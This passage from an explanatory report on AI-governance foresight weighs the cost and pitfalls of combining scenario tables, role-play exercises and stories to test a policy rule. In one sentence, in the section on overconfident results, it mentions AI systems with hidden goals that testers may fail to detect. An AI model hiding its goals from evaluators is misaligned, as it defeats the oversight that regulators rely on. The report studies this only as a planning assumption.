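They would run each case twice, once with the rule and once without. Comparing the last two cases would help show whether deeper access is worth a conflict with the companies. The staff would then write a page on each case to check the order of events. They would also revise the wording of the rule and add any missing variable the players had found to the table. For example, if a company's player escaped the rule by calling the new model an update, the staff would add "what counts as a successor".

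This sequence would take about 620 hours: 100 for the table, 40 to write the situation, 432 for six sessions and 48 for three stories. The Centre for Future Generations also favours blending methods, and notes that foresight for governing technology still lacks standard frameworks. The sequence is a reasonable design, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### The case against combining methods

For one person, 620 hours is more than 15 weeks of full-time work. AI changed a good deal in any 15 weeks of 2026, so the first stage might be out of date by the time the last one ended. A small ministry could also spend its whole budget on the process and have nothing left to hire people who can test AI systems.

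Each stage can also drop the case that matters most. If the staff had an 80% chance of keeping it at each of three stages, it would survive all three only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%). Returning to the table helps only if someone notices what is missing.

The results of a combined study can look more certain than they are. Suppose the officials wrongly believe that testers can detect hidden goals. They build that belief into the table, the facilitator's instructions and the stories, and the rule succeeds in all three. A minister may take this as three separate pieces of evidence, although all three results rest on the same assumption. It would help to have a different group run the exercise and to report the assumption beside the result.

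The choice of cases can also mislead readers. If the staff run sessions only on cases in which the AI system's response matters, readers may forget the many combinations in which the rule caused a delay and little else. In the final account, the staff should state how many combinations each case represents and explain that this number is not a probability.

Avin's call for "a more balanced portfolio" applies to the whole field, so no single organisation has to do everything. A university could maintain the table and publish its reasons, while a government runs exercises on a few cases and outside writers look for loopholes. This would spread the cost and make the same mistake less likely to affect every stage.

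The full sequence makes most sense for a rule that would be hard to reverse and would do serious harm if it were wrong. For a rule that the government can change within a year, it could instead spend about 100 hours on a day of work on a matrix and ten short role-plays of the companies and foreign governments. It could also give everyone involved 45 minutes of probability training, which has better experimental support than most of the sequence.
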